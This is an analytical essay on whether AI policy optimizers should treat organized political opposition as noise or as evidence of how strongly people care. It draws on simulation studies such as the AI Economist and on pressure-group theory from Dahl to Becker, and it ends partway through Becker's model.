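# Political Feasibility Constraints and AI Policy Optimizers: Noise or Information About Values?

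## What AI policy optimizers maximize and where politics enters

A policy optimizer is an AI system that searches for the policy that scores highest on a stated measure of social welfare. It may only advise a government, or it may have the authority to enact the policy it finds. Economists and computer scientists have built such systems for income tax and pandemic restrictions, so far mostly in simulations, where a computer can try thousands of tax schedules without affecting real people.

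In a real country, some people will object to a reform that raises welfare on paper. It may cost one industry a great deal, and that industry may have a trade association, lawyers and allies in the legislature. People or firms who act together to influence policy are called an organized interest. If such a group would stop the reform, the optimizer faces a political feasibility constraint, which is a limit that exists because some people would block a policy even though it is physically possible and legal.

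The constraint is hard for the system to interpret. Fierce resistance might mean that the losers would lose a lot, in which case a measure of social welfare ought to count those losses. Or it might only mean that the losers have money and good connections. The two possibilities can lead to different recommendations, and they often look the same from outside.

### The parts of an optimizer

Suppose a city council asks an optimizer how to clean up the air. The optimizer needs an objective, a formula that turns the predicted results of any policy into a single number, perhaps by adding up years of healthy life and subtracting money lost. Nearly every policy helps some residents and hurts others, so the formula includes welfare weights, which fix how much one unit of gain to a given person or group counts. Counting everyone equally is also a choice of weights. The optimizer then needs a model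 of behaviour to predict how people will respond to new rules. Some drivers might buy cleaner vans, for example, while others register their old ones outside the city. Finally, somebody has to draw up the set of allowed policies, because the optimizer considers only the policies in that set.

Suppose the search returns a ban on old diesel vans. Factories may not be able to make enough electric vans to replace them, which is a physical limit. National law may reserve vehicle bans to parliament, which is a legal limit. Or the van owners' association may threaten to blockade the ring road until the council gives in. Only the blockade is a political limit, though the line between political and legal limits is blurry because many laws were themselves the result of similar pressure. A political limit differs from the others because it consists of people's decisions, and people usually have reasons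 for what they decide.

The council's optimizer can ignore the threat and still recommend the ban as the first-best policy, the one that would score highest if politics imposed no limits. It can treat the threat as a limit on what is feasible, either removing the ban from the allowed set or discounting it for the chance of defeat, and recommend the best of what remains. Or it can treat the threat as evidence and raise its estimate of what the ban would cost van owners. This changes the ban's score itself, though the ban might still rank first.

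Complying with a threat is easy to confuse with learning from it, because both can lead an optimizer to recommend a milder policy. If the association dissolved, an optimizer that had only complied with the threat would recommend the ban again, but one that had revised its estimate of the owners' losses might not, because the owners would still lose the same amount.

### Noise and information

The optimizer tries to estimate preference intensity, which is how much a person gains or loses from a policy in their own judgment, as distinct from which side they are on. One van owner might oppose the ban because it would bring forward a purchase she had planned for next year, and another because he would lose his business, but a ballot would record the same vote against for both.

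Opposition carries information about intensity if it is more probable when losses are large than when they are small. In symbols, with O for organized opposition, the condition is

P(O | large losses) > P(O | small losses).

If the two probabilities are equal, opposition is noise. For example, if the association objects to 95 in every 100 new rules, whatever they cost its members, its objection to the van ban doesn't change the optimizer's estimate of the ban's cost to them. But if it objects to 90 in 100 costly rules and only 30 in 100 cheap ones, its objection is evidence that the ban is costly.

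An association that objects to everything may well stop the ban even though its protest is noise in this sense, so a protest's force is separate from how much anyone can learn from it. Likewise, if the parents of asthmatic children never organize, however much the ban would help them, their absence from the council chamber is no evidence that they don't care.

The definition also covers only the size of a loss. An optimizer might learn from a blockade that the ban would ruin people, and still have to decide how much a euro lost by a van owner counts against a child's asthma attack. It can't determine these welfare weights from the protest alone.

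Opponents may also know whether a policy will work. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a £3.7 billion reform of probation that Britain's Ministry of Justice launched in 2014. The ministry handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies, which it paid by results. Probation staff objected, and in 2016 parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned that the payment model could not work. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive and nobody can attribute them to a single provider, so the ministry was paying for something it couldn't adequately measure. The number of reoffences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. Staff also had their own working lives at stake, so a minister could easily have dismissed their objection as special pleading. Incorporating the objection would have corrected an optimizer's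 model of behaviour, but would not necessarily have added any information about how much the staff stood to lose.

### The AI Economist and the pandemic

The AI policy optimizers built so far have mostly dealt with politics by accident. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa et al., 2021) is the most instructive case. It applied the AI Economist, a system first built to design income taxes, to the American response to COVID-19.

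The simulation has two levels of government. The fifty states and Washington, D.C. each choose how strictly to close things down on a ten-step scale. The federal government chooses a daily payment to residents, from $0 to about $55 per person. Governments at both levels improve by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program adjusts its choices to earn more of a numerical reward. Closures slow infection about a month later and raise unemployment. Payments support a state's economy, which lets the state close more.

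Each government's reward comes from the same formula:

F = αH + (1 − α)E

H is a health index that falls with deaths, and E is an economic index that rises with output. Both are scaled so that staying fully open gives H = 0 and E = 1, and closing everything gives H = 1 and E = 0. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the priority on health. It resembles a welfare weight but applies to kinds of outcome instead of groups of residents, because the simulation assumes that the pandemic and the closures affect everyone in a state alike.

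No governor had ever announced an α, so the researchers worked backwards. For each government they simulated the closures that really happened, then a fully open and a fully closed version, and fitted a curve of the form E = (1 − H)^x to the three results. They then took the α for which the real result was the best point on the curve. A little calculus gives the condition:

α / (1 − α) = x(1 − H)^(x − 1)

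As an invented example, suppose x is 0.5. A state that ended at H = 0.75 and E = 0.5 gets an α of 0.5. A state on the same curve that stayed more open, at H = 0.51 and E = 0.7, gets about 0.42. Economists call this the inverse-optimum method. They assume that an existing policy is optimal for someone and calculate the weights that would make it so.

Politics enters the objective here. Residents of the more open state may have put less weight on avoiding deaths, or restaurant owners may have persuaded the governor to reopen. Either way, α comes out at 0.42, and the optimizer maximizes the resulting objective as though it reflected only what the state valued. Trott and colleagues recognized this danger, at least in general terms. They inferred priorities only to compare trained policies with real ones, and wrote that anyone using such a system in practice should specify the priorities first.

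The trained policies imposed stricter closures at the start of the pandemic and relaxed them sooner. Compared with the real policies in the same simulation, they produced considerably fewer deaths between March 2020 and April 2021, somewhat higher unemployment on average, and 4.7 per cent higher federal welfare. The real policies were optimal by definition under the chosen α, because the calibration assumed that their outcome lay on the frontier of what was possible. The trained policies could still beat them because better timing could reach points beyond that assumed frontier.

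The 4.7 per cent figure deserves some caution. Trott and colleagues fitted the simulation to data from 2020, so the trained governments had the benefit of hindsight. For 2021, the model accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in unemployment and 35 per cent in deaths. They did not endorse using the policies.

The subsidies are more puzzling than the welfare figure. The trained government spent $35 billion on direct payments on average, about an eighteenth of the $630 billion the real federal government spent.

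The simulation's accounting was bound to make a large programme of payments look bad, so it heavily favours the reading that most of the $630 billion was waste. It adds each payment to the receiving state's output, then subtracts the cost of borrowing the money from the national total, at a dollar or more for each dollar paid. A payment therefore never directly improves the federal economic index, and it helps the federal government only by persuading states to adopt stricter closures.

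Political pressure may also explain the subsidies. State governments in the simulation have a motive to want them, since federal money costs a state nothing while the borrowing cost falls on the national accounts. Only 33 of the 51 state-level governments were better off under the trained policies, partly because the subsidies were missing. Unlike real governors, however, the simulated ones can't lobby Congress for money. Because the subsidies went to the general public, the pressure is more likely to have come from politicians courting voters than from a narrow industry and its lobbyists.

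Alternatively, the objective may have left out income security. A cheque helps a family that has lost its wages more than the cheque's effect on average output would suggest. F cannot capture this benefit because the model spreads unemployment evenly across each state's residents, so no particular family is ever in trouble. The calibration could not have detected the omission either, because the reference policies it compared differed in the strictness of closures, not in the size of payments.

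This last reading has the most support, since the omission is visible in the model. Another result supports it too. When Trott and colleagues multiplied the federal ratio α/(1 − α) by four, the trained government paid out $4.4 trillion, about seven times the real sum. The real figure therefore falls between two "optimal" answers whose settings differ only in this ratio. Until someone justifies a value for the ratio, the gap between $35 billion and $630 billion is weak evidence of waste or of anything else. A model with unequal households might still find that $630 billion was too much, but this one cannot show whether it was.

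Politics enters the study explicitly in only one place, the limits on which policies are allowed. Trott and colleagues argued that policy should be simple enough for people to accept and should not change erratically. A simulated state could therefore change its closures at most once every 28 days, and the federal government could change its payments at most once every 90 days. These limits concern the general public's tolerance for change, and no group in the simulation can block a policy.

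### Tax planners built on language models

Later systems replaced the purpose-built learning programs with large language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) has one model play a tax planner and up to a hundred others play workers, with incomes and backgrounds drawn from American census data. The workers choose their hours, and the planner adjusts seven tax rates, by at most 20 percentage points at a time, to maximize the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's income. The welfare weights are therefore explicit, and a unit of utility for someone earning $25,000 counts eight times as much as one for someone earning $200,000. When tax years were long enough for workers to adjust, the planner reached about 90 per cent of the best welfare attainable in the simulation.

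The workers can have grievances, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur's feeling that higher taxes punish success. In one version, each worker reports being satisfied or dissatisfied with its taxes, and dissatisfaction subtracts a fixed penalty from its utility. Resentment enters the objective directly, but only as a yes or no. The researchers set the size of the penalty in advance, so the workers' complaints don't show whether one minds far more than another. In a further version, the workers vote at the end of each year on whether to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger. This is a limited form of politics, in which each worker has one vote and none can form a lobby.

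*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model control of seven tax rates for 50 simulated households over 120 months. It scored the results by multiplying equality by productivity, where equality is based on one minus the Gini index (a standard measure of inequality) and productivity is the households' wealth. This score contains unstated welfare weights, which are a strong choice, though they may be a perfectly good one. Under the usual definition of the Gini index, the score works out to a sum of everyone's wealth with weights that fall from the poorest household to the richest. Among 50 households, a dollar held by the poorest counts 99 times as much as a dollar held by the richest.

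The model never received this formula as its goal. Its prompt listed recent productivity and equality figures and instructed it to set the rates it considered "best for society", with "total freedom" to choose them. So its choices reflected whatever weights it had absorbed in training, and the scorers applied their own weights afterwards.

Wang and colleagues mention politics in passing. They complain that legislative constraints keep the American income tax static, and they note that regressive taxes, which a rival formula produced in their simulation, meet substantial resistance in practice. This resistance counts against the rival formula, but TaxAgent's own rates face none because no household or legislature in the simulation can refuse them.

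### Stakeholders in the objective, and forecasts of their reaction

A different approach takes account of stakeholders' likely objections while the policy is still a draft. *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), a RAND commentary, describes prompts that make a language model imitate a search algorithm. The model drafts a policy, plays virtual stakeholders who criticize it, keeps the changes that raise overall satisfaction of the requirements, and repeats. When the researchers tried this on a strategy for reducing violent crime, the result was more detailed and closer to the evidence than what a plain request produced, but they regard such drafts as fit only for starting a discussion among people. A companion RAND paper, *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025), lists stakeholder needs alongside policy objectives and limits on resources.

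In these prompts, a stakeholder's complaint helps define what a good policy is. That comes close to treating opposition as evidence, but the model makes up the complaints from its description of the stakeholder and what it learned in training, rather than taking them from real opponents. Groups that publish many position papers may well be portrayed more vividly than groups that publish none, which would again give organized groups an advantage.

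Some tools that governments now use keep politics separate from the evaluation of policy. Parlex, a British tool, analyses years of parliamentary debates to suggest how politicians might react to a proposal, according to Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants. Policy Atlas, which the British innovation charity Nesta has piloted in government departments, finds and summarizes evidence on what has worked elsewhere, according to *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026). Neither tool is an optimizer as described here. If Parlex suggests that backbenchers will hate a proposal, an adviser can drop it, press on, or ask them why.

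Forecasting of this kind has become much more elaborate. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,233 laws, regulations and other instruments of AI governance, together with lobbying disclosures, company filings and voting records, to test whether language models can predict if a measure will pass, which of 34 kinds of actor it affects, and whether it helps or harms each one. In predicting passage, a model that also saw the events leading up to a bill scored 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on the jurisdiction scored 0.86, so much of the model's success may come from knowing the jurisdiction.

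For an optimizer, the prediction of who gains and who loses matters more, but the benchmark scores only whether the effect is a plus or a minus. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, American chipmakers got a minus, and NVIDIA later wrote down $5.5 billion. A firm that lost a thousandth of that would have got the same minus. A perfect score would therefore show that a model can predict who gains and who loses, but not how much.

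An earlier pilot, which Le and colleagues report in an appendix and regard as superseded, also used its forecasts to rank policies. Language models played stakeholders such as politicians, voters and AI companies, each with its own incentives, of which AI safety was usually a minor one. Each stakeholder reported a stance from −2 to +2 and how much AI mattered to it at the time. A simulated government then weighted the stakeholders by electoral power and estimated the probability of adoption. The pilot's forecasts were correct for 77 per cent of 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025.

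The pilot collects information on how much an issue matters to people, which is close to preference intensity, and on how much electoral power they have. It then combines these two different things into a final probability. Someone who sees only that probability can't tell whether a measure is in trouble because its opponents would lose heavily or because they command a lot of votes.

The pilot then multiplies the probability of adoption by an estimate of how effective the measure would be. It classes a licence for training the most advanced AI models as "effective-but-unadoptable". The simulated stakeholders give the licence an 8 per cent chance of adoption in ordinary conditions and an 82 per cent chance after an attack on the power grid. If the licence would be worth 100 points once in force, the attack raises its score from 8 to 82. Fierce industry opposition lowers the score by reducing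 the chance of adoption, but the 100 points stay the same however much the industry's members stand to lose.

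## The case for leaving political constraints out

A policy optimizer could report that the licence for advanced AI models scores 100 points and leave politicians to consider its 8 per cent chance of adoption. Economists have traditionally advised governments in roughly this way, working out which policy would do the most good and leaving others to deal with political opposition.

### Counting the same loss twice

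Suppose the council's optimizer estimates that the diesel ban would bring health benefits worth €50 million and cost van owners €30 million, for a net score of €20 million. Then the owners' association blockades the ring road, and an official tells the system to subtract another €25 million for the strength of the opposition. The score falls to minus €5 million, and the council drops the ban. But the owners blockaded the road because of the €30 million, which was already in the calculation. The official has counted their loss nearly twice only because they could organize a blockade, while the gains to parents of asthmatic children, who have no association, are still counted once.

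This argument is right if the €30 million is accurate, because a protest would then give the optimizer no new information about the size of the owners' loss. In practice the figure is an estimate, and analysts usually build such estimates from things that have a price, such as lost profits and the resale value of a van.

Some of the losses people fight hardest over have no price. A worker who leaves a dying town for a better-paid job elsewhere may appear in the figures as a winner, although she has left her parents and the only place she wanted to live. A machinist who becomes a warehouse packer on the same wage appears to have lost nothing, though he has lost a skilled trade and the standing that came with it. Insecurity is also easy to undercount. If each of ten workers has a one-in-ten chance of losing €40,000, a simple estimate records an average loss of €4,000 but leaves out the months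 that all ten spend worrying, including those who never lose the money.

This problem has a long history in trade policy. The economists Glick and Lozada argue that free trade often does lasting harm to workers, and that textbooks obscure the harm with confident claims of net benefit. They want economists to report the effects on each group and leave the judgement about overall welfare to public debate. An optimizer can't follow that advice completely, because it needs a single number to optimize, but it can publish the effects on each group alongside the total.

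An optimizer can also underestimate a loss by assuming compensation that is never paid. In principle, a government can tax the winners from a reform and pay the losers. Frieden (2026), in *The Political Economy of Policies for Structural Change*, points out that taxing winners is politically difficult, and that groups who don't believe they will be compensated oppose reform more strongly. If the council promises €20 million in grants for new vans, the optimizer may put the owners' net loss at €10 million. Owners may well be right to expect the next budget to drop the grants, and those who do will oppose the policy as though they were losing €30 million.

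A protest can be a sign that the optimizer has left out a loss. The optimizer should then estimate that loss and include it in the policy's total losses, rather than lower the policy's score because people protested.

### Whether political obstacles are random

Ignoring politics would do little harm if politics were equally likely to block any policy. Suppose every proposal has a 30 per cent chance of adoption, because ministers resign and scandals fill the agenda regardless of the proposal. A ban on old vans worth 100 points has an expected value of 30, and a charge on them worth 60 points has an expected value of 18. The ban still ranks first, so the optimizer can ignore the 30 per cent. But if the ban has a 10 per cent chance and the charge has a 50 per cent chance, the expected values are 10 and 30, and the charge ranks first.

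Acemoglu and Robinson (2013), in *Economics versus Politics*, list this belief in randomness as one of three justifications that economists give, sometimes only implicitly, for neglecting politics. They attribute it to Jeffrey Sachs and to Abhijit Banerjee, who argued that the Liberian dictator Samuel Doe ran disastrous economic policies because he didn't understand what being president involved. On that account, good advice might have remedied his ignorance.

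Another justification is that politicians basically want to promote social welfare, or have to, because efficient policies keep them in office. Acemoglu and Robinson find this view in the models of Donald Wittman and of Casey Mulligan and Kevin Tsui. The remaining justification accepts that politics matters but holds that "good economics is good politics", meaning that good policy itself loosens political constraints. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny for this view, along with Banerjee and Esther Duflo, and other work by Sachs.

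Wittman's view is awkward for defenders of first-best advice. If elections push politicians towards efficient policies, then a parliament's rejection of the optimizer's top-ranked policy is some evidence that the optimizer made a mistake.

Acemoglu and Robinson reject the other two views as general rules. They argue that systematic forces sometimes turn good economics into bad politics, especially when a reform strengthens groups that are already dominant. They use a simple two-period model to show how today's policy can change who holds power tomorrow. They still want economists to identify market failures and propose solutions, but they object that economists don't study when those solutions will backfire.

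The record of carbon taxes is also evidence that political obstacles aren't random. Economists overwhelmingly support these taxes, yet Frieden notes that most countries make little use of them because the public is hostile to taxation. If the obstacles were random, carbon taxes would fail in some countries and pass in others, rather than failing in country after country. Where governments chose emissions trading instead, they often wrote rules that favoured powerful or politically sensitive industries.

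Frieden's older example is the flood of cheap farm products that reached Europe in the late nineteenth century. Governments could let their farm sectors collapse, protect them, encourage farmers to emigrate, or help them modernize, and only Denmark modernized. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger traced these choices to what each country's interest groups wanted, how well they were organized, and which institutions they worked through. An adviser could at least have tried to find out these things beforehand.

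Frieden concludes that first-best policies without political support are "hardly worth pursuing", and that realism means looking for the best feasible policies. This is hard to dispute as a rule for choosing what to enact, but less convincing as a rule for what an adviser should calculate and publish.

### What a trimmed recommendation hides

Suppose the council's adviser expects the ban to fail and recommends only the charge, which would bring a net benefit of €8 million instead of €20 million. Councillors and voters who see only the charge can't tell that giving in to the association costs the city €12 million, so voters have no reason to ask who gave in. The adviser may also have misjudged the association, which might have accepted a later start date. The philosopher Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, warns that misguided ideas about what is feasible can lead people to settle for less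 than they should and let political agents "too easily off the hook".

Trimming advice to make it politically feasible also changes the adviser's job. The economist Blinder (2024) compares politicians' use of economists to a drunk's use of a lamppost, "for support, not for illumination". An adviser who guesses what the government will accept and then certifies it as optimal provides that kind of support. By contrast, Blinder says the US Congressional Budget Office makes no policy decisions, almost never initiates proposals and tries to be scrupulously neutral, yet its cost estimates shape the details of many policies.

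Political concerns can tempt people to change the analysis itself. In 2013, the political scientist Farrell recommended Acemoglu and Robinson's essay to pundits in *Economists and the theory of politics*. The journalist Matthew Yglesias asked in the comments whether he should pretend that some inefficient arrangements were efficient, because the false belief would help unions, which defend Social Security. Other commenters replied that nobody was asking him to lie. But an optimizer that lowers a policy's welfare score merely because the policy is unpopular does misreport what the policy would do.

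These arguments justify publishing the first-best policy, but not publishing it alone. The adviser can report the ban at €20 million and the charge at €8 million, with an estimated chance of adoption for each. A human adviser might not have time to work out both properly, but an optimizer can rerun the search with different limits. However, the €12 million difference is only as reliable as the objective used to calculate it, as the gap between simulated and real subsidies in the AI Economist study showed.

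### Unwilling is not the same as unable

Calling a policy "infeasible" can make unwillingness to act look like inability. Political philosophers have tried to separate the two. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, says that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. By that test, van owners are able to obey the ban, even if it's certain that they won't.

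Estlund goes further and considers people who can't bring themselves to do what they should. In his example, Bill dumps his household rubbish by the road because he is too selfish to take it to the dump. Bill wishes he had more willpower, but he doesn't. Estlund thinks it would be silly to conclude that Bill may therefore go on dumping. The answer stays the same however many people share Bill's excuse, even if everyone on Earth does.

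David Wiens disputes this in *Motivational limitations on the demands of justice*, arguing that a lack of motivation can limit what justice demands, at least when people have made a good-faith effort to overcome it. Some of the van owners may fall under this exception because they tried hard to find a way to comply.

Even if Estlund is right, his argument defends standards, not recommendations. He calls any institutional proposal that ignores how people will behave "worthless". He explains the difference with Professor Procrastinate, a character invented by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who is asked to review a book for a journal but would never finish the review. The professor ought to accept the assignment and write the review. Given that he won't write it, perhaps he ought not to accept. Similarly, it can be true both that the city ought to adopt the ban and obey it, and that the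 council ought not to adopt a ban that drivers will ignore. Political objections don't undermine the claim that the optimizer's first-best policy would be best if people complied, but they can undermine that policy as a recommendation.

How likely people are to block a policy is a separate question from whether it is permissible for them to block it. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith propose two tests of feasibility, one categorical and one comparative. In *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, Silva (2019) explains these tests in terms of hard and soft constraints. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, make an outcome impossible. Soft constraints only make it less likely, and they include institutions, culture and other people's motivation, but not an agent's own reluctance.

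Silva's example is health care in the United States. Other countries have better and cheaper systems, so he doesn't attribute the failure to reform to a lack of resources. The obstacles are political culture and the vested interests of some voters, politicians and pressure groups, which persuasion or political trades might overcome. Feasibility also depends on who is acting. A volunteer group may need years to change a few votes, but a senator can make a bill more likely to pass just by voting for it. Silva thinks the chance of losing her seat makes the vote risky but no less feasible.

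On this analysis, a lobby's threat should lower an optimizer's estimate of a policy's chance of adoption, but should never remove the policy from the allowed set. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, argues for ranking options by how feasible they are, because an all-or-nothing test is nearly useless in politics. She also stresses that what people can do later depends on what they do now. Someone who speaks no Portuguese can't hold a conversation in it today, but she can take a class so that she can later. Abolishing slavery once looked utopian to many people, and an optimizer that had excluded it would have had no reason to look for the steps that led to it.

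Advice can be one of those steps. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati (1997), in *Will Free Trade with Political Science Put Normative Economists Out of Work?*, cite John Zaller's study of the Vietnam War, which found that policy elites changed their minds, news coverage changed with them, and public attitudes followed. But they also note that economists had known since at least 1959 that higher peak-hour tolls on the Hudson River crossings could make people around New York much better off. Nearly forty years later, the schemes had still not been adopted, and economists had little idea why. Publishing the right answer may help to change politics, but the tolls suggest that this can take a very long time without some study of who is blocking the change.

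### The determinacy paradox

Another objection to including political constraints is logical. An economist can build a model in which policy results entirely from voters, lobbies and politicians pursuing their own interests. If that model were perfect, it would leave nothing for an adviser to change. Jagdish Bhagwati and his co-authors named this the determinacy paradox in 1984.

O'Flaherty and Bhagwati illustrate the point with a model of government debt by Guido Tabellini and Alberto Alesina. Today's majority knows that a majority with different tastes may hold power tomorrow, so it borrows to pay for what it likes and leaves the others to repay. Before knowing which side they would be on, everyone would have preferred a balanced-budget rule, but once they know, the majority always wants to borrow too much. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati compare advising that majority to balance the budget to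 advising the San Andreas fault to be quiet.

An optimizer could have the same problem. Each political constraint removes some of the policies it can choose from. If the optimizer includes every constraint and predicts them all correctly, the only policy left is the one the government was going to adopt anyway.

O'Flaherty and Bhagwati don't think economists can solve the problem by ignoring politics, since real governments don't simply do what economists tell them. They also don't think it helps to advise the people who write constitutions, because those people face political pressures too. New Jersey's constitution, for example, has a section on bingo games for senior citizens. Their solution is that advisers must treat their own advice as a free choice, even if an ideal observer could predict it, because they can't consult that observer before deciding what to say. Advice is then worth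 giving if, according to a good model, different advice would lead to better or worse outcomes.

In symbols, let *a* be the advice, *x* the policy that the government adopts, and *W*(*x*) the welfare that results. The adviser looks for the *a* that maximizes

Σ P(*x* | *a*) *W*(*x*),

where the sum runs over all the policies that the government might adopt. A puppet government adopts whatever it hears, so the best advice is the first-best policy. If political forces have already settled the outcome, P(*x* | *a*) is the same for all advice and the adviser might as well go home. Real governments lie somewhere between these extremes. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati expect advice to work when the adviser knows something the listener doesn't and their interests roughly coincide, which is why they often prefer to advise citizens.

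Dixit (1997), in *Economists as Advisers to Politicians and to Society*, is more optimistic about advising politicians. He calls the paradox false because a political game reaches its predicted outcome only if all the players choose the strategies that lead to it, and many players are large enough for their choices to affect the outcome. But he insists that useful advice must analyze the political process. In the formula, that analysis belongs in P(*x* | *a*), the chance that advice leads to a given policy.

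## The case that group pressure shows how much people care

If political pressure shows how much people care, an optimizer should use it to estimate both the chance that each policy will be adopted and *W*(*x*), the welfare that the policy would bring. Many political scientists and economists have thought that pressure does show this, because groups have the most reason to press hard when they have the most to gain or lose.

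### What a vote leaves out

Suppose 100 households vote on a plan to turn their square into a car park. Fifty-one of them would gain €10 a year each, and the other 49 would lose €200 a year each. The plan passes by 51 votes to 49, and the households end up €9,290 a year worse off in total. If the 49 would lose only €5 each, the plan would leave the households €265 a year better off in total, but the vote would be the same.

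The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), treated this as a basic difficulty for majority rule. He thought even someone who normally accepts the rule might find it "intolerable" when a bare majority slightly prefers one option and a bare minority very strongly prefers the other. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, quote the passage and compare the problem to two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four don't much mind what they do, but Mr. Smith badly wants to sit and chat, because he is too tired for bridge or the cinema and has already listened to chamber music all afternoon. Some theorists would say he should obviously get his way.

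Kendall and Carey don't think that people should win merely because they feel strongly. An optimizer is compatible with this view because it adds up gains and losses, so a great many mild preferences can outweigh one strong one. To do this, it needs information about how strong each preference is.

Dahl didn't expect a better voting rule to supply this information. Wikisum's *Dahl*, an archived set of student notes, quotes him as denying that any constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem. But he thought that in American politics, any "active and legitimate" group had a high probability of making itself heard at some stage. Krouse (1982) explains in *Polyarchy & Participation* that Dahl saw democracy as "minorities rule", in which organized minorities bargain constantly while most citizens pay little attention. On this account, the 49 households could lose the vote and still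 save their square by pestering the councillors.

### Groups that exist and groups that might

The idea that policy results from a contest between groups is older than Dahl's book. In *The Process of Government* (1908), Arthur Bentley described government as a continual adjustment among groups pressing on one another. He thought a group's strength depended on its numbers, intensity and technique. An optimizer can count a group's members but may struggle to separate intensity from technique. For example, five hundred desperate van owners with no lawyer might exert the same pressure as five hundred mildly irritated ones with a very good lawyer.

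David Truman's *The Governmental Process* (1951) built on Bentley's work and addressed an obvious gap it had left, since many people who share an interest have no organization. Truman called them potential groups and argued that they would organize if someone damaged their interest badly enough. Politicians know this and avoid doing such damage. A council that let air pollution double might soon face an association of angry parents, so the parents have some influence even before they organize.

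Truman also thought that overlapping memberships moderate what groups demand. A van owner who has an asthmatic child and belongs to a church that campaigns for clean air may object if his trade association goes too far.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock were not convinced by this second argument. In *Pressure Groups, Special Interests, and the Constitution*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they accept that overlapping memberships restrain groups somewhat. But a person's memberships don't all matter equally on a given question. A steelworker also buys things made of steel, but a steel tariff affects his wage far more than his shopping, so he will probably support it.

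Potential groups are a harder case because the optimizer can't observe them. The parents may be silent only because each is leaving the work to the others, the free-rider problem that the economist Mancur Olson later made famous. Under Truman's argument, silence is a sign of contentment only among people who could organize easily.

### Trading votes

Buchanan and Tullock have their own explanation of how politics reflects the strength of people's preferences. In *Simple Majority Voting*, another chapter of the same book, they point out that a passionate opponent and a lukewarm supporter could both gain if the opponent could offer something in exchange for the supporter's vote. Legislators make such trades all the time by promising to support each other's bills.

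Suppose a city council has one member from each of three districts, North, South and East. A tram stop in North would be worth €100,000 to North and cost South and East €20,000 each. A library in South would be worth €100,000 to South and cost North and East €20,000 each. If the councillors vote on each project separately, both fail by two votes to one. So the councillors from North and South agree to vote for both. North and South each gain €80,000, East loses €40,000, and the city as a whole gains €120,000.

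Assuming North's councillor represents North faithfully, the tram stop must be worth more than €20,000 to North, because the councillor accepted a €20,000 loss to get it. An observer couldn't have learned this from the separate votes.

It doesn't show how much more. Suppose each project were worth only €30,000 to the ward that wanted it. North and South would still make the deal, because each would gain €10,000. East would still lose €40,000, so the city would lose €20,000. The deal looks the same in both cases, and it contains no information about East, whose loss could be several times larger without changing the result.

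East could try to break up the deal by offering to vote for the library if South votes against the tram stop. South would get its library without paying for the stop, and East would lose €20,000 instead of €40,000. North could then make a counteroffer. Buchanan and Tullock show that every majority coalition can be broken up this way, so the final result may depend as much on who made the last offer as on who cared most.

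Vote trading can also make everyone worse off. Buchanan and Tullock describe a township of 100 farmers who vote on repairs to local roads and share the cost through a property tax. Four or five farmers depend on each road. Without trading, no road gets repaired, because almost everyone votes against repairing a road they don't use. With trading, the farmers spend too much.

For illustration, suppose there are 20 roads with five farmers each, and each repair costs €1,000, or €10 per farmer. The farmers on one road need a majority, so they and the farmers on ten other roads agree to vote for each other's repairs. Each farmer pays €110 for the 11 repairs, so the deal is worth making if a good road is worth €120 to each farmer who uses it. But the farmers on every other road make similar deals, and all 20 roads get repaired. Each farmer then pays €200 for a road worth €120. Anyone who refuses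 to trade does even worse, since he pays for other people's roads while his own goes unrepaired.

All this road building shows only that a road is worth more than €110 to each of its users, a little over half of what each of them pays in the end. An optimizer that saw it might conclude, without enough evidence, that the farmers care about roads enough to justify the expense.

Vote trading works best where a few people vote openly and often. In a referendum with a secret ballot, nobody can check whether the other side has kept a bargain. But Buchanan and Tullock think party platforms let ordinary voters make a similar trade. A party can win over someone who cares enormously about one issue even if she dislikes the rest of its programme.

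### Becker's contest

The economist Gary Becker turned the group theory of politics into a mathematical model, in which groups spend money to influence taxes and subsidies. In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), he argued that this contest explains both why governments correct market failures and why they favour the powerful. The version below simplifies a later restatement by Becker and Casey Mulligan in *Essays on Government Growth* (Hall and Khoo, 2021).

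There are two groups, taxpayers and farmers. Taxpayers spend *A* on political pressure and farmers spend *B*. The money may go on lobbyists, advertising or persuading members to turn up. An influence function converts the two sums into a policy:

*T* = *I*(*A*, *B*)

*T* is the amount of money the government moves from taxpayers to farmers. It falls when taxpayers spend more on pressure and rises when farmers do, but each extra euro of pressure has less effect than the one before. The influence function stands in for elections and committees, which the model doesn't describe.

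The budget has to balance, so the tax raises exactly what the subsidy pays out. But the tax costs taxpayers more than *T* and the subsidy is worth less than *T* to farmers, because both change how people behave. Some taxpayers work less, for example, and some farmers plough land that wasn't worth ploughing. Economists call the lost value a deadweight cost. If *D*(*T*) is the deadweight cost on the taxpayers' side and *E*(*T*) the cost on the farmers' side, then

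cost to taxpayers = *T* + *D*(*T*)

value to farmers = *T* − *E*(*T*)

Both deadweight costs grow faster and faster as *T* rises.

Each group then decides how much to spend, taking the other's spending as given. Taxpayers want to minimize the cost of the tax plus *A*. Farmers want to maximize the value of the subsidy minus *B*. Each group keeps spending until its last euro of pressure is worth exactly one euro to it:

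−*I*<sub>A</sub> × (1 + *D*′) = 1

*I*<sub>B</sub> × (1 − *E*′) = 1

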